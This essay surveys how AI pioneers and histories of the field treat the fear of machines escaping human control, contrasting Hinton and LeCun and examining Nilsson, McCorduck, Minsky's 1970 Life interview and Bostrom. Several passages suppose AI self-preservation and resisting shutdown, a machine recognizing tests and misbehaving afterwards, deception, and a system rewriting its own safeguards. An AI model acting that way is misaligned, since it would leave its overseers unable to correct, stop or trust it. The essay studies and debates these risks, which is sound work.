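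Sejnowski is not very worried by them, though. Built In's *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024) reprints some of his reasons. He begins with a survey of 15 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The experts thought catastrophe or extinction from AI almost ten times as likely as the superforecasters did, and they didn't change their minds when they learned of the difference. Sejnowski replies that without data such guesses rest only on prior beliefs, as in debates about extraterrestrial life. This is a fair criticism of the experts' estimates, but it applies equally to the superforecasters' lower ones.

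Sejnowski thinks it is probably a good idea to imagine the worst cases and prepare for them. He reasons that if people found a way to control nuclear weapons and are adapting to the internet, they should be able to live with AI. The comparison is reasonable for human misuse, since people can misuse a bomb, a website or a chatbot. But bombs don't make plans, so eighty years of living with them is little evidence that people could control a machine that makes plans.

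He also rejects a moratorium. Nobody predicts that an "evil superintelligence" will emerge in the next six months, he writes, and researchers in other countries would carry on anyway. The word "evil" makes the danger too easy to dismiss, because Omohundro's argument about machines that protect themselves doesn't require malice.

Li gives the prospect much less weight. The Conversation reports that she calls *The Worlds I See* (2023) a "double helix memoir", with one strand about the science of AI and the other about her coming of age as a scientist. In an interview about the book with Science Friday, she said that the more urgent risks were social, and listed disinformation, changes to jobs, bias and invasions of privacy. She thought public discussion had come to focus too much on the existential danger, and felt a responsibility to correct this.

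This is an argument about priorities, so she doesn't have to deny that machines could ever get out of control. Attention to one danger sometimes takes attention from the other, because newspapers and legislatures have limited time. But it doesn't always, which weakens her argument. A rule that makes companies test their systems, for example, could address both dangers.

In an endorsement printed by Pan Macmillan, Hinton praises Li's memoir and mentions the "awesome potential" and the danger of the technology "she helped to unleash". He doesn't say which danger he means. Readers who know his views might expect a book about AI takeover, and would be misled if Li was mainly worried about bias and disinformation.

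Hinton (2024) himself raised the fear in *Banquet speech*, which he gave at the Nobel banquet on December 10, 2024. The speech has only about 250 words after the salutations. A little over a third cover the new form of AI and its benefits, and a third cover echo chambers, surveillance, phishing, new viruses and autonomous weapons. The remaining 78 words are about an "existential threat" from digital beings more intelligent than people. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said. Laureates normally use the occasion to say thank you, so this is an unusually large share of the speech to give to loss of control.

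In his interview four days earlier, he divided the risks much as this history must. He said that in the short term people are still in charge but are misusing AI, and that in the longer term the machines may take over. He spent about half his answer on each.

LeCun's *When Machines Learn* (2019), published in French as *Quand la machine apprend*, is part memoir and part course in how neural networks work. Bloch describes chapters on learning methods, a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg that ended with LeCun running AI research at Facebook, and a bitter comparison of French and American academic salaries. Bloch doesn't mention machines taking over, but the subject does come up in the book. PrometheusRoot's *Quand la machine apprend*, an unsigned reader's page, quotes LeCun as writing that our fear of a robot wanting to seize power projects the peculiarities of human nature onto machines.

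That page calls for some caution because it also credits the 2019 book with an opinion of ChatGPT, which came out three years later. But the sentence about projection closely matches what LeCun published elsewhere that autumn.

### Whether capable machines would seek power

Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. Hinton and LeCun disagree about control because they differ on a few premises.

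| Question | Hinton | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Will capable machines seek power? | They may, and nobody knows how to prevent it | Not unless people give them the drive |
| Can people fix the machines' goals? | Only by training, much as parents influence a child | Yes, by putting safeguards in the objective |
| How near are such machines? | Even odds within 4 to 19 years of December 2024 | In 2023, still behind a cat |

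LeCun set out his case on the first question in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador a few weeks before his book came out. With the help of a summary in Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*, the argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence gives its owner the means to reach a goal, but not the goal itself.
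2. People want to dominate because the urge helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
3. AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no urge to dominate.
4. People therefore have no reason to expect that intelligent machines will try to take over.

The first step is correct, and many people who fear AI accept it too. A machine could be brilliant and have no goal except counting grains of sand. But the fourth step does not follow from the third, because a machine could resist being switched off without any instinct to do so, as Omohundro had argued. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the same point with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. He called LeCun's claim that machines need not have a self-preservation instinct "simply and mathematically false", according to a copy of their exchange on Parlons Futur.

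Hinton is surprisingly brief on this question. In the banquet speech he asks for research on how to prevent the new beings "from wanting to take control", but he doesn't explain why they would want to. In the interview he points out that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good example he knows is a baby controlling its mother, and he says evolution had to put a lot of work into that.

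LeCun could reasonably object that Hinton's other examples must all come from evolution too. If every clever creature we know has inherited a drive to compete, its refusal to obey stupider creatures may come from that drive rather than from its intelligence. Clever people also sometimes obey less clever ones. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, for example, mostly obeyed generals with no gift for physics. Hinton might answer that the difference in intelligence was small, as he says of the mother and baby.

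His account of how the networks learn suggests a better reply, though he doesn't use it that way. The chatbots learn by imitating enormous amounts of writing by people who inherited the urge to dominate. LeCun is right that a machine has no hormones, but a network could still learn domineering behavior from this writing without having evolved.

The blog post *Lemoine Syndrome* takes LeCun's side and includes Nobel laureates among those who project human motives onto AI. It argues that AI doesn't feel, want or fear anything and is only following orders, even when the algorithm "runs amok". That last concession matters because people would want to stop a machine that has run amok whether or not it has feelings.

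### Whether people can build in the right goals

LeCun replied to Russell that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so people can switch it off then. He also thought that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

The first part of the reply works for fetching coffee, but less well for a job that never ends, such as running a power grid, and people will want machines for jobs like that. The second part depends on everyone being careful. LeCun may be right about most laboratories, but a single laboratory in a hurry could do serious harm if its machine were dangerous enough.

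Hinton's deeper objection is that people don't write a neural network's goals. They write a program that tells the network how to learn. "The system you've got at the end has extracted its structure from the data," he says in the interview. A designer chooses what counts as an error during training and can include safeguards there. But training only guarantees that the network does well on the examples, and many different networks could do equally well on them. Two robots might both stop when told to in every training session, one because it obeys orders and the other because stopping has always brought a reward. They would behave differently the first time that continuing brought a larger reward.

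He compares training to raising a child. People can reward good behavior and punish bad, but above all they can set a good example. He complains that the big chatbots are trained on all the data their makers can get, including the diaries of serial killers, and says nobody would use those to teach a child to read.

Hinton is more cheerful about bias. He says a network trained on past parole decisions that favored white prisoners will favor them too, but engineers can freeze its connections and measure how much it discriminates. People, by contrast, behave better when they know someone is measuring them, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

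This works well for a parole program. It may not work for a machine smarter than the people testing it, because a machine with frozen connections can't learn but can still recognize a test. Goldman (2026) reports Bengio's warning that superintelligent systems might deceive people and try to preserve themselves. Like the Volkswagens, a machine that did both could pass the test and misbehave afterwards.

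Both men have moved beyond pure warning or pure reassurance. According to PureSource News, Hinton proposed in August 2025 that engineers give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care for and protect people. This proposal follows directly from his example of the baby and brings him closer to LeCun, since both now hope to design machines that are kind to people. But LeCun thinks competent engineers would do this as a matter of course, while Hinton thinks they don't yet know how. According to a University of Toronto summary of an October 2024 press conference, Hinton said that we don't know how to avoid the catastrophic scenarios "at present".

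The mother also has a disadvantage as a model, because she may stop her child, for its own good, from doing what it wants, and the child can't overrule her. People in the care of a machine modeled on her would be safe but not in charge, which is close to the ending of Asimov's last robot story.

Bengio moved in the other direction, toward optimism. He had been one of the field's most alarmed researchers for several years, but Fortune's interviewer found in January 2026 that his new research had changed his outlook "by a big margin". His case shows that someone can take the danger as seriously as Hinton does and still expect a technical solution.

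LeCun also has more general grounds for confidence. A reviewer for Le Quotidien du Médecin got the impression from his book that problems with AI should be solved thanks to AI. McCarthy had given Fredkin much the same answer in the 1970s, and both answers have the same weakness if the machines have goals of their own. The answer is often sensible for misuse, because one program can filter another's spam.

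### How near such machines are

In a January 2016 dossier from the Collège de France, LeCun said he understood the public's fears but thought them exaggerated. Networks at that time learned to recognize a car from thousands of pictures labeled by people, whereas a child learns mostly without labels. Until researchers solved the problem of learning without labels, he said, they could not build intelligent systems.

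In his 2019 book, as PrometheusRoot quotes it, he wrote that deep learning systems were incapable of logical reasoning and had less common sense than an alley cat. He added that nobody could build a machine approaching the power of the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons and runs on about 25 watts. He gave the example "The sculpture doesn't fit in the box because it's too big." A person knows at once that "it" is the sculpture, but he thought a machine would need a model of the physical world to work that out.

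These examples are now out of date. Chatbots handle such sentences easily, and Hinton has pointed to an AI system that proved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures using an unexpected branch of mathematics. LeCun can still say that a system trained on text doesn't understand boxes the way a cat does, but that no longer offers much reassurance to someone who fears a machine that reasons and plans in words.

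In December 2024, Hinton said that a year earlier he had thought there was an even chance of AI smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, so now, he joked, it must be 4 to 19. Both ranges run from about 2028 to about 2043, so a year of rapid progress had not changed his dates. He also allowed that it might take much longer.

He has sounded more urgent since then. According to Zhao (2025), he said that AI was advancing faster than he had anticipated and that there might not be enough time to learn to live safely with superintelligence. In June 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he expected beings much smarter than us to exist soon.

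Whether superhuman machines are near and whether they are dangerous are separate questions, and LeCun could be wrong about the first and still right about the second. If he is right about drives, a superintelligent machine built next year would be harmless unless somebody misused it. If Hinton is right, a later arrival would only give people more time to prepare. The date matters most to people who are unsure about the drives, because it determines how long they have to find out.

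### Science fiction and outside alarmists

These accounts mostly omit the legends that open Nilsson's history. Sejnowski's 2024 book begins with chatbots, and LeCun opens with the years when hardly anyone wanted to work on neural networks. The researchers describe a small group of believers whom everyone thought wrong until they turned out to be right. Hinton tells this story through two childhood memories. His atheist parents sent him to a Christian school, where he was sure everyone else was mistaken, and he heard a radio program about geologists who had dismissed continental drift.

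Hinton was right about neural networks when few others believed in them, so he may trust his own judgment when people call him an alarmist. But LeCun belonged to the same small group and was equally right about neural networks, so their shared past doesn't show which of them is right about the dangers of AI. Hinton also tells young researchers that most of their unpopular ideas will be wrong.

Fiction still comes up, mainly as an explanation of the fear. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) reports that LeCun called fears of extinction "preposterous" and said films like *The Terminator* had conditioned people to expect a threat. This is McCarthy's literary problem again, with a newer film as the example, but LeCun supports it with an argument about drives, which McCarthy seems not to have given McCorduck. In Stockholm, Hinton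 used the association with fiction to make the opposite point. After describing machines that might want control, he ended his speech by saying, "They are no longer science fiction."

The people who voice the fear have changed more than the fear itself. Ford (2018), introducing *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, named Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Henry Kissinger among those giving dire warnings, and noted that none of them was an AI expert. Nilsson had also placed the worriers outside the field in "But Should We?". That division became hard to maintain after May 2023, when Hinton left Google to speak freely. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether these machines would become more intelligent than us.

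Critics of the fear therefore need other labels. Sejnowski writes that "naysayers have existed throughout history", which is true but doesn't show that they were wrong. Hinton is blunter and more even-handed. He calls anybody crazy who says either that it will all be fine or that takeover is inevitable. Fortune reports that he puts the chance of superintelligent AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.

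In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, LeCun says that a few companies' control of closed AI systems is a "much bigger danger than everything else". He opposes people who want to keep AI systems closed for security. Hinton thinks it is crazy to release the *weights* of large models, the numbers that training has adjusted, because one person could then retrain a model to help design a virus. Each man's proposal would reduce the risk he fears but increase the one the other fears, so this disagreement has practical consequences long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine.

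LeCun has since left Meta, Facebook's parent company. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. His earlier argument for open models suited Meta, which gave its models away, though that was no reason for him not to believe it.

### The builders' own part

When the Nobel interviewer asked Hinton what he could have done differently, he said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner. He had always thought that superintelligence was a long way off and that the problem for now was just to make machines more intelligent. He noted that Turing had implied in the early 1950s that machines smarter than us would finish us.

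Sejnowski describes almost exactly this habit in his book. He quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as saying that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and make it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. Sejnowski presents this as guidance from the past, then recommends moving forward optimistically. Oppenheimer's remark is at least as good an argument for discussing what to do with a technology before building it.

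Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade at the company. Hinton says he didn't yet believe the danger was close. That may excuse his silence about AI takeover, but Mitchell worked on harm that AI was already doing, which people could see without believing in superintelligence.

Li faced a more ordinary conflict when Google's proposed partnership with the Pentagon caused controversy while she was chief scientist of Google Cloud. Digitopoly's *A Review of Fei-Fei Li's book, The Worlds I see* (2024) describes her memoir as a series of linked personal episodes, a form that suits showing how such conflicts feel to the person in them. PrometheusRoot's reader found LeCun's pages on Facebook much less searching and compared those on its AI ethics to press releases.

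Hinton doesn't think any one person's choices made much difference to the result. He told Zhao that without him AI would have arrived only a week or two later. Historians of science would probably agree that someone else would have found these methods, though a week or two seems too modest an estimate. If he is right, he has little reason to reproach himself for his inventions. His warnings depended more on him, because few people could have given them with the same authority. Before leaving for Stockholm, he said in the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton* that the Nobel Prize would make people take him more seriously about AI risks.

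In January 2026, Hinton told the BBC that he was "very sad" about what AI had become, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). That August he shared a stage with Li and the AI researcher Andrew Ng. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) covers their views on cybersecurity, jobs and education.

In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, the journalist Wright (2026) recalls talking to Hinton long before the prizes and the warnings. This older record of Hinton's thinking may help to test his memory of it. Wright says he failed to grasp the power of Hinton's approach at the time, and wonders whether Hinton himself grasped it.

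## What the histories leave out and what they can prove

Reporters regularly ask Hinton and LeCun whether they worry about losing control of machines, so their views are on record. For the views of AI's founders, readers depend largely on the histories, in which many founders never mention danger. Some may not have worried, while others may have kept their worries to themselves or told someone who left them out of a book.

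### How many pages the fear gets

Counting pages is a crude way to measure an author's interest in a subject, but it doesn't require guessing about motives. Under a strict rule, a page counts if it has at least one sentence about real or future machines becoming more intelligent than people or escaping human control. Mentions of legends, fiction, unemployment, dependence on machines and human misuse of them don't count.

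In Nilsson's web version, the fear of machines beyond human control appears on about five of roughly 640 pages of text, or less than 1 percent, while research on checkers programs gets ten pages. Lewis Thomas's protest is on page 396. Good, Schwartz, Vinge, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute are on pages 647 and 648, and pages 652 and 653 contain Nilsson's own questions about superintelligent machines and his paragraph on Omohundro.

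The strict rule is harder to apply to McCorduck, who mixes the fear with other objections to AI. A looser rule, which counts every page in the parts or sections about AI's critics and its consequences, allows a rough comparison with Nilsson. The publisher's page counts for the five parts of *Machines Who Think* total 411, including 47 for "Resistance" and 63 for "The Tensions of Choice".

| What counts | Pages | Share of the text |
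|---|---|---|
| McCorduck, "Resistance" | 47 of 411 | 11% |
| McCorduck, "The Tensions of Choice" | 63 of 411 | 15% |
| Nilsson, opinions of onlookers and consequences of human-level AI | 22 of about 640 | 3% |
| Nilsson, strict rule | 5 of about 640 | Under 1% |

By the looser rule, McCorduck gave these subjects about 27 percent of her book, nearly eight times Nilsson's share. But many of her pages are about Taube and Dreyfus, who didn't fear clever machines, and much of her last part is about other subjects. About twelve of Nilsson's 22 pages likewise discuss arguments that the mind isn't a machine or that brains differ from computers, more than twice as many as he gave to machines that might surpass us.

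The strict count has a different weakness, because it counts a page with one sentence on the subject as a full page. Counting lines would reduce Nilsson's five pages further. A short passage can also be more memorable than a long one. Fredkin's story about Sam and George takes a few minutes to read, but most readers will remember it at least as well as they remember Taube.

### Who appears in Nilsson's index

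Nilsson's history has a 31-page index, which makes it easy to look up people who had published warnings before he wrote it. The table lists some of them and the role in which each appears.

| Person and warning | Pages in the index | Appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler, 1863 letter | None | Absent |
| Norbert Wiener, books and articles, 1950 to 1964 | 49, 51, 78, 148 | Technical forerunner |
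| Alan Turing, 1951 prediction that machines would take control | Eleven pages between 56 and 650 | Technical forerunner who thought AI possible |
| I. J. Good, 1965 article | 150, 158, 647 | Turing's wartime colleague, then the source of the intelligence explosion |
| Edward Fredkin, interview in McCorduck's 1979 book | 157 | Member of an early laboratory |
| Lewis Thomas, 1980 column | 396 | Someone who warned |
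| Stephen Omohundro, 2007 lecture | 653 | Someone who warned |

Of the five people in the table who warned before 1980, only Good has an index heading connected with his warning. A reader could easily conclude that hardly anyone worried until a physician objected in 1980.

The most striking omission is Wiener's worry about machines. His 1960 article in the prominent journal *Science* had the subtitle "As machines learn they may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". Nilsson's index lists Wiener on pages about feedback, the Dartmouth meeting and machine translation, and for a photograph. The omission may be innocent, because Nilsson was writing about ideas that ended up in programs. Engineers built feedback into working machines, but nobody built anything from the warning.

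Fredkin is a similar case. Nilsson knew McCorduck's book, since he cites it when discussing Dreyfus, but his index lists Fredkin for only one page, in the chapter on the computers, laboratories and funding of the 1960s.

Nilsson's index has no headings for risk, safety or ethics, and the only one that begins with the word "control" is for the Control Data Corporation, a computer company. It does have entries for golems and for HAL 9000, which is listed on three different pages. A missing entry doesn't prove that Nilsson left something out, since the index also omits Asimov and Čapek, whom he discusses in his first chapter. But the index does suggest what he, or whoever compiled it, expected readers to look for.

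### Minsky and the electronic person

The index also has no entry for *Life* magazine, which had published a long article about Nilsson's own robot, Shakey. This wheeled machine at the Stanford Research Institute could find its way around a few rooms and push blocks. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, described watching it push a ramp up to a platform, roll up the ramp and knock a block off. He named Nilsson as one of three men who had led the project over the previous two years. The issue's contents page (Time Inc., 1970) advertised "the fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own".

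The article's most famous passage is about future machines rather than Shakey. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would start educating itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

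Minsky next says in the article that people's limited minds might not be able to control such machines, and that he feared a spiral like Good's intelligence explosion might get out of hand. When Darrach asked why nobody could just unplug such a machine, Minsky answered that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defenses would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians were only about three years behind. He said of the computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

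The article also discusses a possible safeguard: programmers could instruct a supercomputer to test its important decisions for their value to human beings. But a computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that canceled those instructions, even without malice. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert therefore thought people would have to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything essential. Minsky said he had warned the Pentagon "again and again" that the research was entering dangerous country, and that the people there didn't seem to understand.

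There are good reasons to distrust this article. Darrach called Turing "Ronald", so he may have made other mistakes. He also read a lot into Shakey's behavior. When the robot stopped in front of a platform, he got gooseflesh because he thought it was "thinking the same thing" he was. Minsky reportedly insisted later that Darrach had misquoted him. Even an accurate quotation might mislead, because Minsky enjoyed saying startling things. In Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, the journalist John Horgan passes on an associate's advice to check whether Minsky meant an outrageous remark before using it.

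But Darrach did check the timetable with other researchers. Many thought it wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years", although all agreed that such a machine would come. It would have been strange to ask them about a number that Minsky had never mentioned, but readers have only Darrach's word for their answers too. Minsky was certainly capable of optimism, since Nilsson's index has an entry for "his optimistic 1968 prediction".

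Minsky's complaint about being misquoted matters most for the number of years. The worry about control has better support, because he also raised the possibility of a disaster with McCorduck, for a book he had no reason to think hostile. Fredkin, his colleague at MIT, made similar remarks to her about pets and pulling the plug. Either man may have got these ideas from the other, so they can't be counted as independent witnesses, but their agreement makes it unlikely that Darrach invented the conversation.

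When McCorduck complained of scurrilous publicity about Shakey, she very probably had this article in mind. Her irritation is understandable, because Shakey could understand only about 100 words of written English and was no threat to anyone. But calling the article scurrilous also makes Minsky's fears look like a journalist's exaggeration. People who write about AI hype have mostly cited the passage for its failed prediction. They can quote the three to eight years without mentioning that Minsky also said in the article that people needed to solve the problem of control first.

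### Bostrom's claim about the pioneers

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the pioneers of AI expected human-level machines but mostly didn't contemplate smarter ones. He added that they mostly didn't accept that their work might involve risk, and didn't give safety even lip service, let alone serious thought.

The evidence is against Bostrom on machines that surpass people, at least for the field's leaders. McCorduck considered four men the founders. Simon and Newell predicted such machines in their 1957 talk, Minsky discussed them with Darrach in 1970, and McCarthy, if Fredkin reported him correctly, had proposed asking an artificial intelligence what to do. Good wasn't one of the four, but Bostrom quotes his argument for an intelligence explosion.

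Bostrom's claim about risk is better supported. Fredkin couldn't get his colleagues to worry, and Newell's list of the field's disputes doesn't include the issue. The danger Simon described to Darrach was that people with nothing to do might succumb to "the diseases of leisure". Darrach also described lesser figures in AI who were too absorbed in their circuits to wonder what effect they might have on the world. Nothing in Nilsson's table of contents or index points to a project from the field's first decades for keeping an intelligent machine under control.

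"No lip service" goes too far, however. Minsky's remarks to Darrach and McCorduck were at least lip service, and some appeared in a magazine that millions of people read. Some researchers had also tried to think about consequences more systematically. Nilsson's last chapter excerpts a 1973 conference paper by Oscar Firschein and colleagues, "Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society". Their title covers much more than loss of control, but they accepted that their work would have effects.

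Bostrom's claim is about what the pioneers thought, but the histories record only what somebody asked them, what they answered and what the author decided to print. A worry could go unrecorded at any of these stages. Simon and McCorduck hardly discussed AI when they met for sherry, some of Fredkin's colleagues deliberately kept quiet, and Nilsson's index lists Wiener for topics other than this worry.

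A pioneer's silence in the histories is stronger evidence of calm if most real worries reached print. Suppose 50 of 100 pioneers privately worried. If the histories recorded one worry in five, 10 pioneers would appear worried and 90 would appear calm. But 40 of those 90, or 44 percent, would have been worried too. That is close to the 50 percent among all pioneers, so a reader would learn very little from a given pioneer's silence. If the histories recorded four worries in five, 60 pioneers would appear calm and only 10 of them, or 17 percent, would have been worried, so silence would be fairly good evidence of calm.

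Nobody knows how common the worry really was, but the rate was probably closer to one in five. When Darrach asked directly about the dangers, Minsky and Simon expressed worries. Ross Quillian, a computer-memory expert, told him he hoped that people and machines would get along, but that if he had to choose a side, his loyalties went "to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." Darrach wanted a frightening story and would have left out the dull answers, so his article overstates how common the worry was. Still, that one magazine article contains more of it than Nilsson's strict page count would suggest for a whole generation.

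The histories can show that some pioneers worried about machines beyond human control, and they are good evidence that the field did little about it, but they can't show that most pioneers never considered the danger.

### Garvey's criticism of insiders

Garvey (2018) gives a different reason for caution in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. He argues that AI's history is hard to understand because insiders and developers have written most of it, usually from a narrowly American point of view. His examples are McCorduck, Crevier, Nilsson and a book by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Garvey was then a doctoral candidate in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society influence each other.

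Garvey's own account of 1956 to 1996 is about money. AI researchers won their early funding with promises, such as Simon and Newell's that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In their reply to Bellman, the two men said they wanted intellectual leaders to concern themselves with developments only a decade away. Garvey thinks the promises attracted the Defense Department's research agency, which cut AI funding in the 1970s after they went unmet.

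Garvey argues that Feigenbaum then turned from promises to threats. In 1981 Feigenbaum praised Japan's plan for a new generation of computers in an invited speech in Tokyo. Back home, he visited computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. Garvey says the plan was a basic research project with no commercial products. But soon after *The Fifth Generation* came out, the United States responded with a consortium of 13 corporations and a billion-dollar military program.

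The danger in this story is Japan, not machines escaping control, but the story shows that people in AI could raise money by frightening the government. Readers should consider whether an insider's warning served the same purpose. Minsky's warnings to the Pentagon don't look like a sales pitch, since he was telling his main funder that the research it paid for was dangerous. But he also mentioned that the Russians were close behind, an argument that had often helped raise money.

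Feigenbaum's alarm was a warning about Japan. Garvey calls it a threat because, like a promise, it commits the speaker to a future course of action, but this isn't quite right. Someone who warns that a house will burn doesn't commit himself to doing anything, as he would if he threatened to burn it down. A warning can also benefit the person who gives it and still be true, so finding out who profited is only the first step in checking it.

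The other difficulty is where Garvey got his evidence. His account of how researchers exaggerated comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who told Crevier that researchers felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal than in their last. Garvey relies on an oral history for Feigenbaum's tour and its effect on Congress. In it, Feigenbaum told Nilsson that the book "definitely helped sell that project". Both were candid admissions to a sympathetic listener. An outsider might have got them too, but McCorduck's experience suggests that no historian of science was trying to in the early days.

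The insiders did not hide this part of the story either. Nilsson's index has an entry for the Japanese project's "role in selling the U.S. Congress on Strategic Computing", the military program. He gives a chapter to Japan's plan and the British and European responses, and he also writes about the laboratory in Edinburgh. His book is still mostly about Americans, so Garvey is partly right, but "narrowly" is unfair to it.

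Garvey's essay also shows that insiders aren't the only ones who leave out the fear. He discusses unemployment at some length, including a government bibliography of more than 800 publications on automation between 1956 and 1963. He covers Japan, and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. But he doesn't mention any worry about a machine nobody could stop, although Minsky's warning appeared in a popular magazine during the period he covers.

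### What forecasters take from these books

People who try to predict when human-level AI will arrive also use the field's history, to judge how reliable earlier predictions were. Muehlhauser (2016) made a short study of this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was looking into the risks of advanced AI. He had encountered the view that AI has gone through repeated bouts of hype, and wanted to know whether today's forecasters should correct for them. Open Philanthropy's website has a copy of a catalogue record for Crevier's history, printed about four months before the September 2016 version of the study. The printout shows that somebody there looked the book up, but not how much the study's conclusions depend on it.

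Insider histories can mislead a forecaster because their authors remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. If twenty researchers say "not in my lifetime" and one says "within eight years", the eight-year prediction is much more likely to end up in a book. A reader who finds that nearly all the predictions in these histories were too early may have learned more about which predictions make good anecdotes than about the judgment of researchers in general. Reading several histories doesn't solve the problem if they repeat the same few predictions.

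Minsky's remark in *Life* is a good example. Taken alone, it implies that the field's forecast in 1970 was three to eight years. But Darrach's article also reports that many of Minsky's colleagues doubted this, and that others thought the finer processes of the human mind would never fit into circuits. A forecast of fifteen years was also far too early, but it is a different mistake from eight, and the people who said "never" did not predict too early a date.

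A survey avoids some of this because it counts cautious answers along with bold ones, so the 1973 paper by Firschein and colleagues is a better starting point for a forecaster than any single quotation. Nilsson cites it in connection with the Delphi method, in which organizers question a panel of experts in several rounds and show them each other's answers between rounds. Historians could use such surveys too, since a panel asked about losing control of machines would have left a record of who wasn't worried as well as who was.
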